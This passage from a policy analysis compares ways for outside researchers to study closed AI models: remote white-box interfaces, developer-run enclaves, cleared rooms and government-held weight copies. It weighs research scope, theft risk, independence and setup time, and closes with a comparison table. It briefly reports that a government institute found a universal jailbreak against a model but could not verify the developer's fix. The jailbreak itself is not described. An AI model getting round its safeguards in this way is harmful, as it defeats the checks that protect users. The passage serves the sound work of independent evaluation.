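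The researcher is less independent than with an open model, because the developer can see every request and close the connection. The terms of METR's remote tests were also stricter than those it later obtained on site. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary for Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. A contract could give remote researchers the same publication rights that METR now has at Anthropic.

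### What a government site could still add

Researchers cannot share some test material with a company. CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories use classified data to measure models' knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, according to CSET. They can do much of this by prompting a model in a classified cloud, as the nuclear weapons agency did with Claude. Training a probe to detect knowledge of nuclear weapon design is harder, because researchers would have to run secret statements through the model and record its activations. The finished probe might itself be classified, and a remote interface outside the classified network would not work for this research.

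The developer could build a cleared room in its own offices, as defence contractors often do, and invite government researchers to bring their material there. This would keep the weights in the company's possession, but the room would need accreditation and staff with clearances, so it might be no quicker to set up than a government site. For classified white-box work, the main choice is therefore whether the company or the government hosts the facility.

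The argument from independence has more to do with the terms of access than with a secure facility. In April 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that worked across many requests, after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version and so had to rely on the company's word. A copy of the weights would not have been enough to check the fix, because it would not have included the service's filters. UK AISI needed a right to test the finished service before release.

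A government copy would help more with questions about the model itself. Researchers could choose their own experiments and keep their suspicions private until they published, though they would still rely on the developer to deliver each new model. The best argument that researchers can be independent without a government copy is METR's agreement with Anthropic, which guarantees the right to publish and to criticise redactions. However, Anthropic can decline to renew it.

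Alternatives to a government copy are weakest at ensuring continued access. A developer might withdraw a model in the middle of a study because of a dispute, a court order or bankruptcy. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which protects against deletion but gives outsiders no right to use them. A developer could go further and leave an encrypted copy with a neutral custodian, who would release it only under agreed conditions. This extra copy would also need guarding, but it would be safer than one that researchers use every day.

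An enclave would stop working when its keys expired. Only a government-held copy would keep working whatever the company did, which is why developers are reluctant to provide one. For many studies, an open-weight model is an acceptable fallback. A group that loses access to a closed model can keep developing its methods on an open-weight one, but it cannot finish investigating the closed model.

### The options compared

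The times in the table are rough estimates for a first working project, based partly on past cases. Anthropic took about a month from Amodei's essay to METR's arrival, and OpenAI took about two months to sign its agreements. Los Alamos took seven months from its agreement with OpenAI to the launch of o3, but it already had a cleared site and a supercomputer. The theft risk is the risk each option adds to the risk at the developer. For a second copy, this was about two percentage points a year in the earlier illustration.

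| Option | Research scope | Added theft risk | Independence | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Any method, but no findings about a particular closed model | None for the original file; altered versions may need guarding | Complete | Weeks, with suitable computers |
| Work at the developer's site | Potentially everything, including training data and staff interviews; usually no classified material | A few more insiders, but no second copy | Depends on the contract; the developer chooses the evaluators and can redact | One to three months for unclassified work |
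| Remote white-box interface | Probes, steering, gradients and fine-tuning within approved limits; no classified material on an ordinary network | Low with strict output limits; higher for a model otherwise kept offline | Low unless the contract protects publication; the developer can see requests and end access | Several months for a basic version; a year or more for a well-tested one |
| Developer-run enclave | Most white-box methods, with approved code; classified material possible | A second site, with the developer's keys as a safeguard | Moderate; private questions are possible, but the developer can withhold keys | One to two years at a cleared site; longer for SL5 |
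| Government-held copy | Any method that needs only the weights; classified material possible | Highest; a second site whose administrators may be able to copy the file | High once the weights arrive, but each new model needs the developer's consent or a law | Seven months or more at an existing cleared site; years for SL5 |
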